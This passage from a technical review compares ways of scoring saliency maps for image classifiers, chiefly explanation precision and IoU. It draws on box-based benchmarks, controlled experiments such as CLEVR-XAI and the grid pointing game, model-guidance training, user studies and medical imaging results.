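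Object size affects the chance level, but it cannot explain Li and colleagues' 77.6%. With the ImageNet average of 36% as the chance level, Jung and Oh's 47.8% for Grad-CAM corresponds to a corrected score of about 0.19. For 77.6% to give the same corrected score, Li and colleagues' boxes would have to fill about 72% of the picture. A uniform map would then score about 72%, far above the 55.7% that RISE scored on the same pictures.

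The effect of the network is harder to judge. Zheng and colleagues also tested a ResNet18, as did Naidu and colleagues, and Grad-CAM's score rose by only about one point in both cases. But the networks they compared were trained on all 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues' network was trained on only 100 kinds of animal, and may therefore have relied more on the animals. Its Grad-CAM maps had a mean value of only 0.084, so most of each map was dark. The other papers don't report the sizes of their Grad-CAM maps.

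The two highest scores come from overlapping groups of researchers, whose papers link to the same code. A shared processing step, such as the treatment of low values, could therefore have raised both scores.

Jung and Oh's min-max scaling may have caused the smaller gaps. Naidu and colleagues used a VGG-16 and apparently similar pictures, and got 42.7% instead of 47.8%. Under the min-max formula, a chance level of 36% would require the smallest value in a typical map to be about 42% of the mean. That is unlikely for Grad-CAM, which sets negative values to zero, so its maps usually contain some zeros.

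The closeness of the scores in two of the papers may be a clue. All six methods that Naidu and colleagues tested with a VGG-16 score between 42.5% and 43.2%, and Zheng and colleagues' four lie within half a point of each other, while Jung and Oh's six span 4.7 points. If the boxes did not line up with the resized pictures, or if a constant were added to every map, every method's score would move towards chance and the differences between methods would shrink. Both papers report resizing the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels, but neither describes how it converted the boxes.

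Tests of faithfulness vary in the same way. The "average drop" is the percentage by which the classifier's confidence falls when its input is only what the map marks. For Score-CAM on ImageNet with a VGG-16, this drop was 31.5% in the original paper, 29.9% in Jung and Oh's and 66.0% in Naidu and colleagues'. Zheng and colleagues list exactly the same average drops as the Score-CAM paper for all five older methods. They probably reused these figures and added a Shap-CAM result measured on their own pictures.

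The advantages claimed for new methods are small compared with a spread of almost 38 points. With a VGG-16, IS-CAM led by 0.10 points, Shap-CAM by 0.29 and LIFT-CAM by 0.56. On the ResNet18, IS-CAM scored slightly below Grad-CAM.

A small lead can still be real, because all methods in a paper are scored on the same pictures, so much of the variation between pictures cancels out. For IS-CAM's lead over Score-CAM to be at least twice its standard error on 2,000 pictures, the difference between their scores on each picture would need a standard deviation of no more than about 2.2 points. None of the three papers reports this standard deviation, though it could be calculated from the individual scores. A lead that recurs in several papers is better evidence of a real difference. Grad-CAM++ scored higher than Grad-CAM in all six papers, by 0.2 to 2.5 points on the networks in the table, but this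 advantage disappeared on the ResNet18.

### Grad-CAM++ and the fixed threshold

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) introduced Grad-CAM++ to produce maps that cover the whole object and all objects of a class, and they measured localization by IoU. They illustrated Grad-CAM's weakness with three activation grids of 80 cells each, in which 15, 4 and 2 cells respond to parts of an object. Grad-CAM gives the grids weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts come out faint. Grad-CAM++ changes how the gradients are averaged so that all three parts are equally bright.

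Suppose the three parts do not overlap and together make up the whole object. After scaling, Grad-CAM gives them values of 1, 0.27 and 0.13. Keeping every non-zero cell gives both methods an IoU of 1. At a threshold of 0.25, Grad-CAM loses the smallest part and its IoU drops to 19/21, or 0.90. At 0.5, it keeps only the largest part and its IoU is 0.71, while the IoU of Grad-CAM++ stays at 1. Explanation precision is 1 for both methods because neither marks any background.

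The results on real photographs are similar. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared both methods on a VGG-16, using the bounding boxes of PASCAL VOC 2012 and the same three thresholds for each method.

| Threshold | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

They regard the growing gap as support for their view that Grad-CAM's maps generally have lower values on the object. But lower values also mean that a fixed threshold keeps less of a Grad-CAM map, which lowers IoU even if the remaining pixels are well placed. The lead is 0.10 at a threshold of 0.25, but only 0.05 when each method is scored at its best of the three thresholds.

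Taking the square root of every value in a Grad-CAM map would remove the gap between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ at a threshold of 0.5. This leaves the order of the pixels unchanged but turns 0.25 into 0.5, so both methods would score 0.28 at that threshold.

Part of the gain in IoU reflects the distribution of brightness, and part may reflect better coverage. If the classifier did use the smaller parts, making them visible is a real improvement. Chattopadhyay and colleagues recognize that a map can agree with a box without showing what the network used, and they introduced the average drop for that reason. On ImageNet, the average drop was 36.8% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% for Grad-CAM. But Jung and Oh point out that this measure tends to favour maps with large values, because such maps leave more of the picture visible. The same brightness may therefore have improved both scores.

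The difference in brightness between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ may not appear on every network. In Li and colleagues' experiment, their mean map values were almost identical (0.0838 and 0.0836), and Grad-CAM++ was one point more precise.

### Scores in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use different scores. READ reports the mass share alongside IoU, Serianni and colleagues use their own variant of IoU, and Wan and colleagues list both kinds of score in their survey.

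*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applies attribution localization, another name for the mass share, to a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and two convolutional networks. It covers methods that pass the class score back through the network, layer by layer, until each pixel has received a share. The paper describes this calculation as a game between two players, one for the positive contributions and one for the negative. Changing the rules gives new explanation methods.

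On the transformer, one of these methods scored 0.711, localizing better than all the methods it was compared with, including some designed for transformers. Its score fell to 0.624 when the calculation used ordinary gradients to pass through the attention blocks. This drop is far larger than the margins between the successors of Score-CAM.

The score of 0.711 comes from the configuration that the researchers selected for its localization. A low "temperature", one of the adjustable settings, concentrates the calculation on the strongest paths through the network. If this also concentrates the map on its highest values, choosing the temperature by the mass share could reward the kind of sharpening that squaring a map's values produces.

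The same work describes a case that no comparison with a box can detect. When the researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, some maps still looked similar to the originals. But the paths by which the calculation reached the pixels had changed, and measuring the distance between the two sets of paths distinguished the trained network from the randomized one. Explanation precision would be about the same for both networks because it depends only on the finished map.

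## Experiments in which the relevant region is known or trained in

When a map scores badly on an ordinary photograph, either the map is wrong or the network used something outside the box. Some researchers rule out the second possibility by building pictures in which only a known region can matter. Others train the network to rely on the region inside the box. In both kinds of experiment, researchers know something about what a good map should show, and they can use that to compare explanation precision with IoU.

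### Questions that pick out one object

Arras and colleagues gave their network a rendered scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each of the 10,000 scenes in their CLEVR-XAI collection contains 3 to 10 simple objects at random places on a grey surface. The question determines which object matters, so the reference region within a scene changes with the question. A map that always marks the centre or traces every outline therefore can't do well.

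The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 questions about single objects correctly, and the table covers only those answers. "Mass" is explanation precision, and "rank" is the share of the top $n$ pixels that lie on an object of $n$ pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the answer's score back through the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to what each neuron contributed. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the actual image.

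| Method | Mass, target | Rank, target | Mass, large targets | Rank, large targets | Mass, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradients | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

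The last column shows where the mass outside the target fell. Integrated Gradients put 71% of its mass on the target and 97% on objects of any kind, so 26% fell on the wrong objects and 3% on the background. Grad-CAM put 68% of its mass on the background.

Guided Backpropagation did much better than its reputation as an edge detector suggests. About four fifths of its mass on objects was on the target (0.58 out of 0.72), whereas a method that only traced outlines would average about a third or less in scenes with at least three objects.

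The network may also have used evidence outside the target, such as its shadow. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the test with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. LRP's precision rose slightly to 0.87, while Grad-CAM's stayed at 0.09. Grad-CAM's low score on these questions is hard to attribute to the network using other parts of the image. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains part of the low score, since the method did better on large targets.

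The scores also depend on the network's confidence and on the choice of baseline. LRP's precision rose from 0.85 to 0.90 when the network was almost certain of its answer. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures with a black baseline. Its much higher results in the table come from a baseline set to the average colour of the training images. The method multiplies each gradient sum by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a baseline close to the grey of the surface gives the surface almost no mass, however the network uses it. Part of the method's 97% is therefore due to the plain background, and a photograph has no single background colour to subtract.

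### Where mass and rank disagree

Explanation precision and the rank score order the methods similarly overall, and for most methods they favour the same settings. But on large targets, plain gradients and Grad-CAM both have a rank score of 0.55, while their explanation precision is 0.82 and 0.29 respectively.

The rank score compares regions of equal size, so an average of 0.55 implies an average IoU between 0.38 and 0.55. IoU at equal size therefore may not distinguish the two methods, even though one places nearly three times as large a share of its mass on the target. A likely reason is that the gradient map has a few very bright pixels on the object while its other pixels are disordered, whereas the Grad-CAM map is broad and peaks near the object.

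The way the maps are processed adds to this gap. The best explanation precision came from squaring the three colour values at each pixel and summing them, which concentrates a map's mass. Grad-CAM has only one value per pixel, so it doesn't benefit from this step.

LRP's results suggest that the network relies on only part of the object. When only large targets were counted, LRP's precision rose from 0.85 to 0.91, but its rank score rose only from 0.72 to 0.73. Unlike explanation precision, the rank score uses a fixed pixel count, which penalizes maps that mark only part of a large object.

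For harder questions, choosing the reference region takes judgment even when the scene is fully controlled. Suppose a question asks about the other objects that are the same size as a small brown sphere. The relevant region could be the sphere alone, the sphere and the other small objects, or every object that a step-by-step solution would consider. Arras and colleagues scored all three definitions. In that order, average precision was 0.82, 0.84 and 0.91 for LRP, and 0.67, 0.70 and 0.87 for Integrated Gradients. The scores rise partly because a larger region has a higher chance level, and it's unclear which definition best matches what the network did.

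### Networks trained to follow a known rule

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, controlled both the images and the network's reasoning. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels with a black background and contain some combination of a letter (A or B), a 10 by 10 box and a 4 by 4 box. They labelled the images by a rule, trained a network on them, and checked its answers separately for each combination of objects. Because the combinations differ in single objects, comparing the answers shows which objects change them.

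A simple rule depends on one object. For example, the label might be 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. A complex rule involves several objects. One of them works as follows:

- If the large box is present, the label is 1 when the small box is also present and 0 when it is absent.
- If the large box is absent, the label is 1 for the letter B and 0 for the letter A.

Kim and colleagues scored 15 methods and variants in two ways. For IoU, they blurred each map and kept its highest-valued pixels, matching the number of pixels in the relevant object. They also calculated explanation precision, which they call "attribution focus level", separately for the relevant and irrelevant objects. They set the pass mark at 0.5 for both scores. This is stricter for IoU, because when the explanation and the object are the same size, an IoU of 0.5 requires a precision of two thirds.

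Under simple rules, most methods passed on average, whichever score was used. Only plain gradients, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation failed on average on explanation precision. Chance explains little of the passes, since the large box fills only 2.4% of the picture.

Under complex rules, every method's average IoU was below 0.5. Explanation precision also fell for every method, although Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT narrowly reached the pass mark. Average precision hides weaker results on some types of image. Under the rule above, 13 of the 15 methods had their lowest precision on images with the large box and the letter B. The letter has no effect on the correct answer for these images, but most of these methods gave it more mass than the box.

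Precision and IoU led to different diagnoses of the failures. Under complex rules, precision on the irrelevant objects rose, for some methods almost to 0.5, which showed that the explanations' mass had moved to the wrong objects. IoU with those objects stayed low. When an image contained more irrelevant objects, precision on the relevant objects fell even under a simple rule, but IoU hardly changed.

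Kim and colleagues explain this with an invented map. A relevant object of 247 pixels has the value 1, an irrelevant object has the value 0.8, and the background has 0.001. The 247 highest pixels are exactly the relevant object, so its IoU is 1 and that of the irrelevant object is 0. Explanation precision is 0.75 for the relevant object and 0.24 for the irrelevant one. Both objects would look bright to a viewer. Precision describes this map better, because IoU counts only the 247 highest pixels and so leaves out the irrelevant object, which is only slightly fainter.

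Under the complex rules, the label is 0 when the large box is present and the small one is absent. An explanation map can mark the large box, but it can't mark the absence of the small box, which is the reason for the label. Kim and colleagues count only the large box as relevant in this case.

Their treatment of the letter is open to a similar objection. They verified that the network gives the right label whatever the letter is, but attribution methods explain the numerical score behind the label. In images without the large box, the letter B is evidence for the label 1. When the large box is present, the B could still move the score toward 1, but not far enough to change the label. A map that marked the letter would then explain the score accurately, although it violates the rule. Some of the failures under complex rules may therefore be smaller than they appear.

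In either case, a user could not have told from the Integrated Gradients maps which rule a network was following. Integrated Gradients was one of the better methods, but its maps highlighted nearly every object under all the rules.

### Tiles in place of boxes

Moritz Böhle and colleagues devised the grid pointing game in 2021 and used it again in *B-cos Networks* (2022). The evaluator arranges ordinary photographs of different classes in a grid and computes a map of the whole grid for one of those classes. The score is the share of the map's positive mass that falls in the tile showing that class. This is explanation precision with the tile as the reference region. Nobody needs to draw boxes because the evaluator already knows the tile's borders.

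With $n$ tiles of equal size, the chance level is $1/n$ for every picture, unlike with ImageNet boxes. For a three-by-three grid, it is about 0.11. The test also identifies maps that don't depend on the class. If a method produces the same map for every class, the shares in the $n$ tiles add up to 1, so its average score over all the classes is exactly $1/n$, even if the map traces edges perfectly or always marks the middle.

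Explanation mass on context inside the correct tile counts as correct, so highlighting a bicycle's rider, for example, does not lower the score. This makes the test fairer to faithful maps, but it can't show whether a network uses the object or its surroundings.

IoU would make little sense in this game, because only a map that filled the whole tile could score 1, and nobody would want such a map. The design establishes only which picture the evidence should lie in, and explanation precision tests only whether it lies there.

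*B-cos Networks* used the game to compare explanations taken from a network's own calculation with those from external methods. For any given picture, the layers of a B-cos network are together equivalent to a single set of weights, which give each pixel's contribution to the class score. Maps of these contributions localized better than any external method applied to the same networks, and better than every method applied to the conventional networks from which the B-cos networks had been converted.

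LIME and Grad-CAM often did well in the game too. Grad-CAM scored only 0.09 on CLEVR-XAI, and the size of the regions may explain much of the difference, because a coarse map can pick out one photograph among nine more easily than a small sphere among ten objects.

One weakness of the method is that pasted grids differ from the images networks are usually trained on. The method also assumes that the other tiles contain no evidence for the class. Grass in one tile might count as evidence for "sheep", the class of another tile, and a faithful map would then lose points for showing it.

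### Training maps to stay inside boxes

Rao and colleagues changed the network instead of the pictures. They took classifiers trained on ImageNet and trained them further on PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO 2014, with a second loss that compares the explanation map with the boxes of a class. They call this model guidance. Two of the four losses they tested correspond closely to the two scores:

$$\text{energy loss} = -\,\text{explanation precision} \qquad\qquad L_1\text{ loss} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} |r_i - a_i|$$

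Here $r_i$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and the $L_1$ loss uses positive map values scaled so that the highest is 1. The $L_1$ loss is the average difference between the map and a completely filled box. It is also tied to soft IoU, because the difference between the larger and the smaller of two values is their absolute difference:

$$1 - \text{soft IoU} = \frac{\sum_i |r_i - a_i|}{\sum_i \max(a_i, r_i)}$$

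The earlier example, where the box fills 30% of the picture and the object fills 18%, shows the consequences. Lower losses are better.

| Marked region | Energy loss | $L_1$ loss | Precision, box | IoU, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, all on the object | −1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| The object exactly | −1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| The whole box | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60%, including the whole box | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

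The energy loss is the same for the first three regions, so the network can rely on a small detail. The $L_1$ loss keeps falling until the map fills the whole box, including the background inside it.

Guidance can improve the maps at the expense of classification, so Rao and colleagues compared whole sets of trained models. They varied the weight of the second loss and kept every model that no other model beat on classification, explanation precision and IoU together. They mostly present the results as curves, without a single pair of scores for each loss, but the winners are clear:

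- **Explanation precision:** the energy loss gave the best trade-off with classification, on both datasets and with every type of network.
- **IoU:** the $L_1$ loss gave the best trade-off, with few exceptions.

The winner therefore depends on the metric, largely because each training loss is close to one of the metrics. A network trained on explanation precision should score well on it, so its score is not independent evidence that its maps are good. But the metrics can also give different rankings without such training, as they did for LIME and occlusion in Chen and colleagues' 2026 test on simulated signals.

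A third measure is more informative because neither loss contains it. Some of the VOC test pictures also had masks, which Rao and colleagues used to calculate what share of the mass inside the box lay on the object. The energy loss did better than the $L_1$ loss on every network. The $L_1$ loss does worse because its target is a map that fills the box evenly, and in the example such a map has only 60% of its mass on the object. But the energy loss does not distinguish the object from background inside the box, so the networks must have relied more on the object for another reason, most likely because it is more useful for classification.

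### Few boxes and careless boxes

Boxes cost money, so Rao and colleagues also tried guidance with very few of them. With boxes for 25 VOC pictures, or 1% of the training set, the largest gain in explanation precision was 23.0 points, with a drop of 0.3 points in F1, a common measure of classification performance. The largest gain in IoU was 1.4 points, with a drop of 2.5 points in F1. Judged by IoU alone, the boxes would have seemed to achieve almost nothing. Boxes for 10% of the pictures gave results similar to boxes for all of them.

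In another experiment, the researchers enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% or 50% and scored the maps against the original boxes. Both scores hardly changed for models trained with the energy loss but got markedly worse for models trained with the $L_1$ loss.

Geometry explains this difference. If each side of a box grows by 50%, its area grows by a factor of 2.25. A map that fills the enlarged box has a precision and an IoU of 1/2.25, or 0.44, against the original. A map that marks a detail of the object lies inside both boxes, so enlarging the box need not change it. The energy loss is therefore the safer choice when annotators draw boxes loosely, even if the goal is a high IoU.

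### Did the network change, or only its map?

If the map improves after guidance, the network may now rely on the object, or training may have changed the map while the network still uses the background. Testing how the network classifies unusual pictures helps to tell which.

Rao and colleagues used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, much like those in Serianni and colleagues' 2025 test. In training, every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land, so a network could classify the birds correctly from the background alone. They provided bounding boxes for 1% of the training pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures of waterbirds on land, a combination absent from training, that each network classified correctly. "Layer" is the part of the network the map was taken from.

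| Network and layer | No guidance | Energy loss | $L_1$ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | 43.4 | 56.1 | 51.1 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, input | 53.7 | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, final layer | 53.7 | 60.7 | 55.4 |

Guidance clearly changed what the B-cos network used, and the energy loss helped more. Guidance at the input layer made the ordinary network worse at recognizing these birds but better at recognizing landbirds over water. The results varied by several points between runs, so the decline may be partly chance. But Rao and colleagues found that input-level maps of ordinary networks are noisy and hard to train. If a map reflects the network's reasoning poorly, training the map to stay inside a box may do little to change that reasoning.

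On VOC and COCO, more guidance usually lowered classification performance. The test pictures contain the same context as the training pictures, so a network that ignores the rider loses a useful clue that the picture shows a bicycle. A network with higher explanation precision can therefore classify worse, unless the context is going to change.

### From controlled pictures to ordinary ones

Rankings of methods do not carry over reliably even from one controlled design to another. Guided Backpropagation is among the better methods on CLEVR-XAI but fails under Kim and colleagues' simplest rules. Grad-CAM comes last on CLEVR-XAI, does reasonably well under the simple rules and often does well on grids. Object size, network type and map processing all differ between these tests, so none of the rankings can be assumed to hold for a large classifier on holiday photographs.

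Plain backgrounds probably make the results too favourable. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst-case precision of every method was far below 0.5, even under simple rules. The trend under complex rules was the same with two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16, so it does not depend on their small network. But all these networks learned artificial rules about a few shapes, whereas an ordinary classifier may combine dozens of cues that no experimenter has listed.

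Guided networks are also a special case, because they show what a network can learn to rely on when it is trained with bounding boxes. An unguided network may use quite different evidence, so a map that scores worse on that network may be just as faithful.

Most of these designs establish which object matters but not which part of it. A network can detect the colour of a sphere from a small patch, and it may recognize a box from one corner, so a low IoU or low coverage is as hard to interpret here as on ordinary photographs. To test completeness, an experimenter would have to control the evidence within the object, for instance by making two otherwise identical objects differ in one small patch.

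## Studies with people and on medical images

Controlled experiments can test whether a map marks what a network used, but not whether the map helps the person looking at it. Testing that requires people to attempt a task with right and wrong answers, using different kinds of explanation. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) set such a task in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* and compared people's results with three scores based on ImageNet boxes.

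### Judging an AI's answers with a heatmap

Participants saw a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and had to decide whether the label was right. One group got nothing else. Each of the other groups got one kind of explanation as well:

- a Grad-CAM map
- an extremal perturbation map
- a map from a salient object detector, which finds the most conspicuous object without consulting the classifier
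- the three training pictures of the predicted class that the network treats as most similar to the photograph (nearest neighbours)

The researchers ran the task on ImageNet and on Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120 breeds. For each dataset, they used 150 pictures that the network classified correctly, 150 that it got wrong, and 150 that they had altered slightly to make it fail. Volunteers recruited online answered 40 questions, ten of which checked that they were following the instructions. The results include only the people who passed these checks, 161 for ImageNet and 159 for Stanford Dogs.

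| Shown with the label | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three heatmaps did not differ significantly, so a map that did not depend on the classifier was about as useful as two that were meant to explain it. On dog images, people shown extremal perturbation maps or nearest neighbours did significantly worse than people shown no explanation.

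The results for heatmaps are better when the altered pictures are left out and the rest are weighted by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. People were then correct in up to 88.8% of their decisions with a heatmap and 84.8% with the confidence alone. A rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was correct in 80.8% of cases.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used nearest neighbours averaged 76.7%. These groups are very small, but lay participants also scored higher with nearest neighbours on ImageNet.

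### Box scores and correct decisions

To compare people's decisions with automatic scores, Nguyen and colleagues scored the Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation maps against ImageNet boxes. They used the pointing game, IoU at each method's best threshold, and weakly supervised localization, which requires a box drawn around the map to have an IoU above 0.5 with the annotated box. They did not measure explanation precision.

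The results use the 150 unaltered pictures per dataset that the network classified correctly. The paper's description of the metrics mentions 300 correctly classified pictures per dataset, but 300 is the total number of unaltered pictures, half of which the network misclassified.

For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for weakly supervised localization. For Grad-CAM on dogs and extremal perturbation on both datasets, all correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. The highest correlation, 0.22, means IoU accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between pictures. People often decided correctly when the map's IoU was below 0.2.

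The correlations are weak partly because there were few answers. The 161 people each answered 30 scored questions, spread over 450 pictures and five conditions, so each combination of picture and explanation got about two answers. If the true chance of a correct decision averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 points between pictures, two answers per picture would reduce any correlation to about 63% of its real size. The observed 0.22 would then correspond to about 0.35, which is still modest, and the correlations near zero would stay near zero.

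A more serious limitation is that the network had classified all 150 pictures correctly, so someone who accepted every label would have scored 100%. The correlations therefore show only whether well-placed maps encourage people to accept correct labels, not whether such maps help people catch mistakes, which is a major reason for looking at explanations.

Heatmaps with high explanation precision may not help people notice wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right. In one of their examples, the network labels a bee-eater as a lorikeet. A heatmap that marked the bird would have high explanation precision against the bird's box, but would give the user no reason to reject the label. Three pictures of lorikeets make the mistake easier to see, because lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the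 photograph lacks.

The dog results support the same conclusion. Lay people can already see where the dog is, but they need to know which feature identifies the breed. The heatmaps often marked a broad part of the body instead. Extremal perturbation, which had the second-highest explanation precision in the SCOUTER comparison on ImageNet animals, had the lowest user accuracy on dogs. The two experiments used different networks, so this is only a hint that high precision does not make a map useful.

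Explanation precision might still predict people's accuracy better than the three metrics in the study do. To test this, an evaluator would need to calculate it for the same maps and compare it with people's decisions, preferably on the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. For the mistakes, the evaluator would first have to decide what a good map of a wrong label should mark.

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% (from about 30 errors to one), and they read about 25% faster. The heatmaps had an average IoU of 0.72 and a pointing accuracy of 0.91 against outlines of the tumours.

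These results don't establish that good localization caused the improvement. The radiologists always read the images without maps first, so seeing them a second time may have helped. The averages also don't show whether accuracy improved more on images with better-placed maps. A stronger design would give half the radiologists the maps first and compare each map's score with the change in accuracy on that image.

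### Small signs of glaucoma

In medicine, the sign that decides a diagnosis may fill only a small part of the annotated area. Li and colleagues designed SCOUTER's penalty on explanation size partly for such cases, and tested it on ACRIMA, a public set of photographs of the back of the eye. The network had to distinguish healthy eyes from eyes with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. With the strongest penalty from their ImageNet experiments, it classified every test image correctly, compared with 98.6% for an ordinary classifier.

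SCOUTER's maps marked small spots on blood vessels in the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Glaucoma enlarges a hollow in the disc called the optic cup, which changes the shape of the vessels. Doctors confirmed that the marked spots made clinical sense. Information Bottleneck Attribution also produced small regions, but some were in irrelevant or uninformative places.

The supplement shows maps for three eyes with glaucoma, and two doctors validated them. Three examples can show that the method is able to produce sensible maps, but not how often it does. If only 37% of a method's maps made sense, three maps picked at random would still all make sense about one time in 20. The evidence is weaker still if the researchers chose clear examples for the figure.

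The doctors could confirm that a vessel changed shape at the marked spot, but not that the network relied on it. Their approval also does not show that the maps would improve a diagnosis. The network made no mistakes on the test images, so the experiment could not show what the maps look like when the network is wrong.

Li and colleagues report no explanation precision for the eye images. Scoring it against an outline of the whole disc would have added little, because a map of an uninformative patch of the disc would get the same perfect score as a map of the deformed vessel. IoU would be low for both. To distinguish the two maps, doctors would have to outline the deformed vessels rather than the whole disc.

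The supplement comes closer to this in a second application, the diagnosis of hardened arteries. Circles on three images show roughly where the disease has changed the wall of a vein. SCOUTER's maps lay mostly within the circles, while Information Bottleneck Attribution missed the symptom in two of the three images and SS-CAM marked the wrong vessels in two. Measuring explanation precision against such circles on a few hundred images would be a proper test.

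*PulmoX-Net* (2026), which classifies chest X-rays, includes a larger check by clinicians. They reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. They judged that 95% of the maps matched the expected area of disease completely or partly, but saw attention to image artefacts in 9%. With 100 maps, the true rate of visible artefacts could reasonably lie between about 4% and 16%, a far narrower range than three maps allow. However, all the maps came from correctly classified images, and the 95% figure does not separate complete matches from partial ones.

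### Radiologists and heatmaps on chest X-rays

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) directly compares heatmaps with radiologists. The researchers asked two radiologists to outline ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and used these outlines as the reference. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each. Their agreement with the reference shows how well a human expert does on this task.

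The researchers tested seven explanation methods. Grad-CAM with a DenseNet121 generally located the findings best, so they compared it with the second group of radiologists. They used IoU and the hit rate, another name for the pointing game. The comparison covers only findings that the network detected, so missed diagnoses did not lower the maps' scores.

The table gives the results from the preprint of July 2022.

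| | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM's average shortfall | 26.6% | 29.4% |
| 95% confidence interval | 18.1% to 35.0% | 15.0% to 43.2% |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 of 10 | none |
| Shortfall on lung lesions | 76.2% | 65.9% |

In the journal version, published that October, the average shortfall fell to 24.0% for IoU and stayed at 29.4% for hit rate. Grad-CAM did clearly worse than radiologists on both metrics, so the choice of metric does not change the main conclusion. The difference between the two averages means little because their confidence intervals overlap so much.

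The choice of metric changes the conclusion for individual findings. By IoU, Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and, by 56.1%, on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). By hit rate, it did not significantly beat them on any finding.

One possible reason is that consolidation often has blurred edges, so two careful radiologists may draw quite different outlines with a low IoU. A broad heatmap can score higher because IoU penalizes leaving out part of the reference more than adding an equal area outside it. The same radiologists may still easily place a point inside the affected area.

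The two scores can also differ sharply on a single image. Saporta and colleagues show a map for fluid around the lungs that has an IoU of 0.078 but counts as a hit, because its highest point is inside the reference outline. The hit is more informative for a radiologist checking whether the network relied on the right area, while the low IoU is more informative for measuring how far the fluid extends.

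Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, its IoU was 0.163 and its hit rate 0.357, even though the network classified them accurately, with an AUROC of 0.969 out of 1. Saporta and colleagues caution that either the network or the explanation method could cause poor localization. A network might recognize a tube from a short section or from other signs that the patient is seriously ill, and neither score distinguishes these cases from a bad map.

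*MedicalPatchNet* (2026) still uses the hit rate on these outlines to compare its built-in explanations with those of other methods, although the hit rate ignores how widely a map spreads.

### When sharper maps score worse

Higher resolution can lower a score based on IoU even when the network is just as accurate. Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023), in *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance*, trained the same type of network on chest X-rays at different resolutions. They drew a box around each connected bright area in the networks' Grad-CAM maps and counted the box as correct if its IoU with the annotated box was at least 0.1. In the table, "boxes correct" is the share of drawn boxes that were correct, and "images correct" is the share of images with at least one correct box.

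| Finding and resolution | Boxes correct | Images correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, 256 pixels | 0.946 | 0.964 | 0.906 |
| Enlarged heart, 1,024 pixels | 0.242 | 0.536 | 0.908 |
| Nodule, 256 pixels | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.761 |
| Nodule, 1,024 pixels | 0.326 | 0.611 | 0.803 |

Wollek and colleagues found that, for an enlarged heart, the high-resolution maps marked the correct region but covered only parts of the annotated box. A box drawn around such a part counts as incorrect if it is less than a tenth the size of the annotated one, however well placed. If the map breaks into several pieces, at most one can count as correct, which further lowers the share of correct boxes. The paper calls this share "precision", which is different from explanation precision.

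The explanations for nodules improved at the higher resolution. Nodule boxes fill only about 0.5% of the X-ray on average. At 256 pixels, the network's last grid has 8 by 8 cells, so each cell covers about three times the area of an average nodule box. At 1,024 pixels, a cell is smaller than the box. But the low-resolution maps also marked the wrong places, so the coarse grid was not the only problem. The results come from just 28 images of enlarged hearts and 18 of nodules, but the changes are large.

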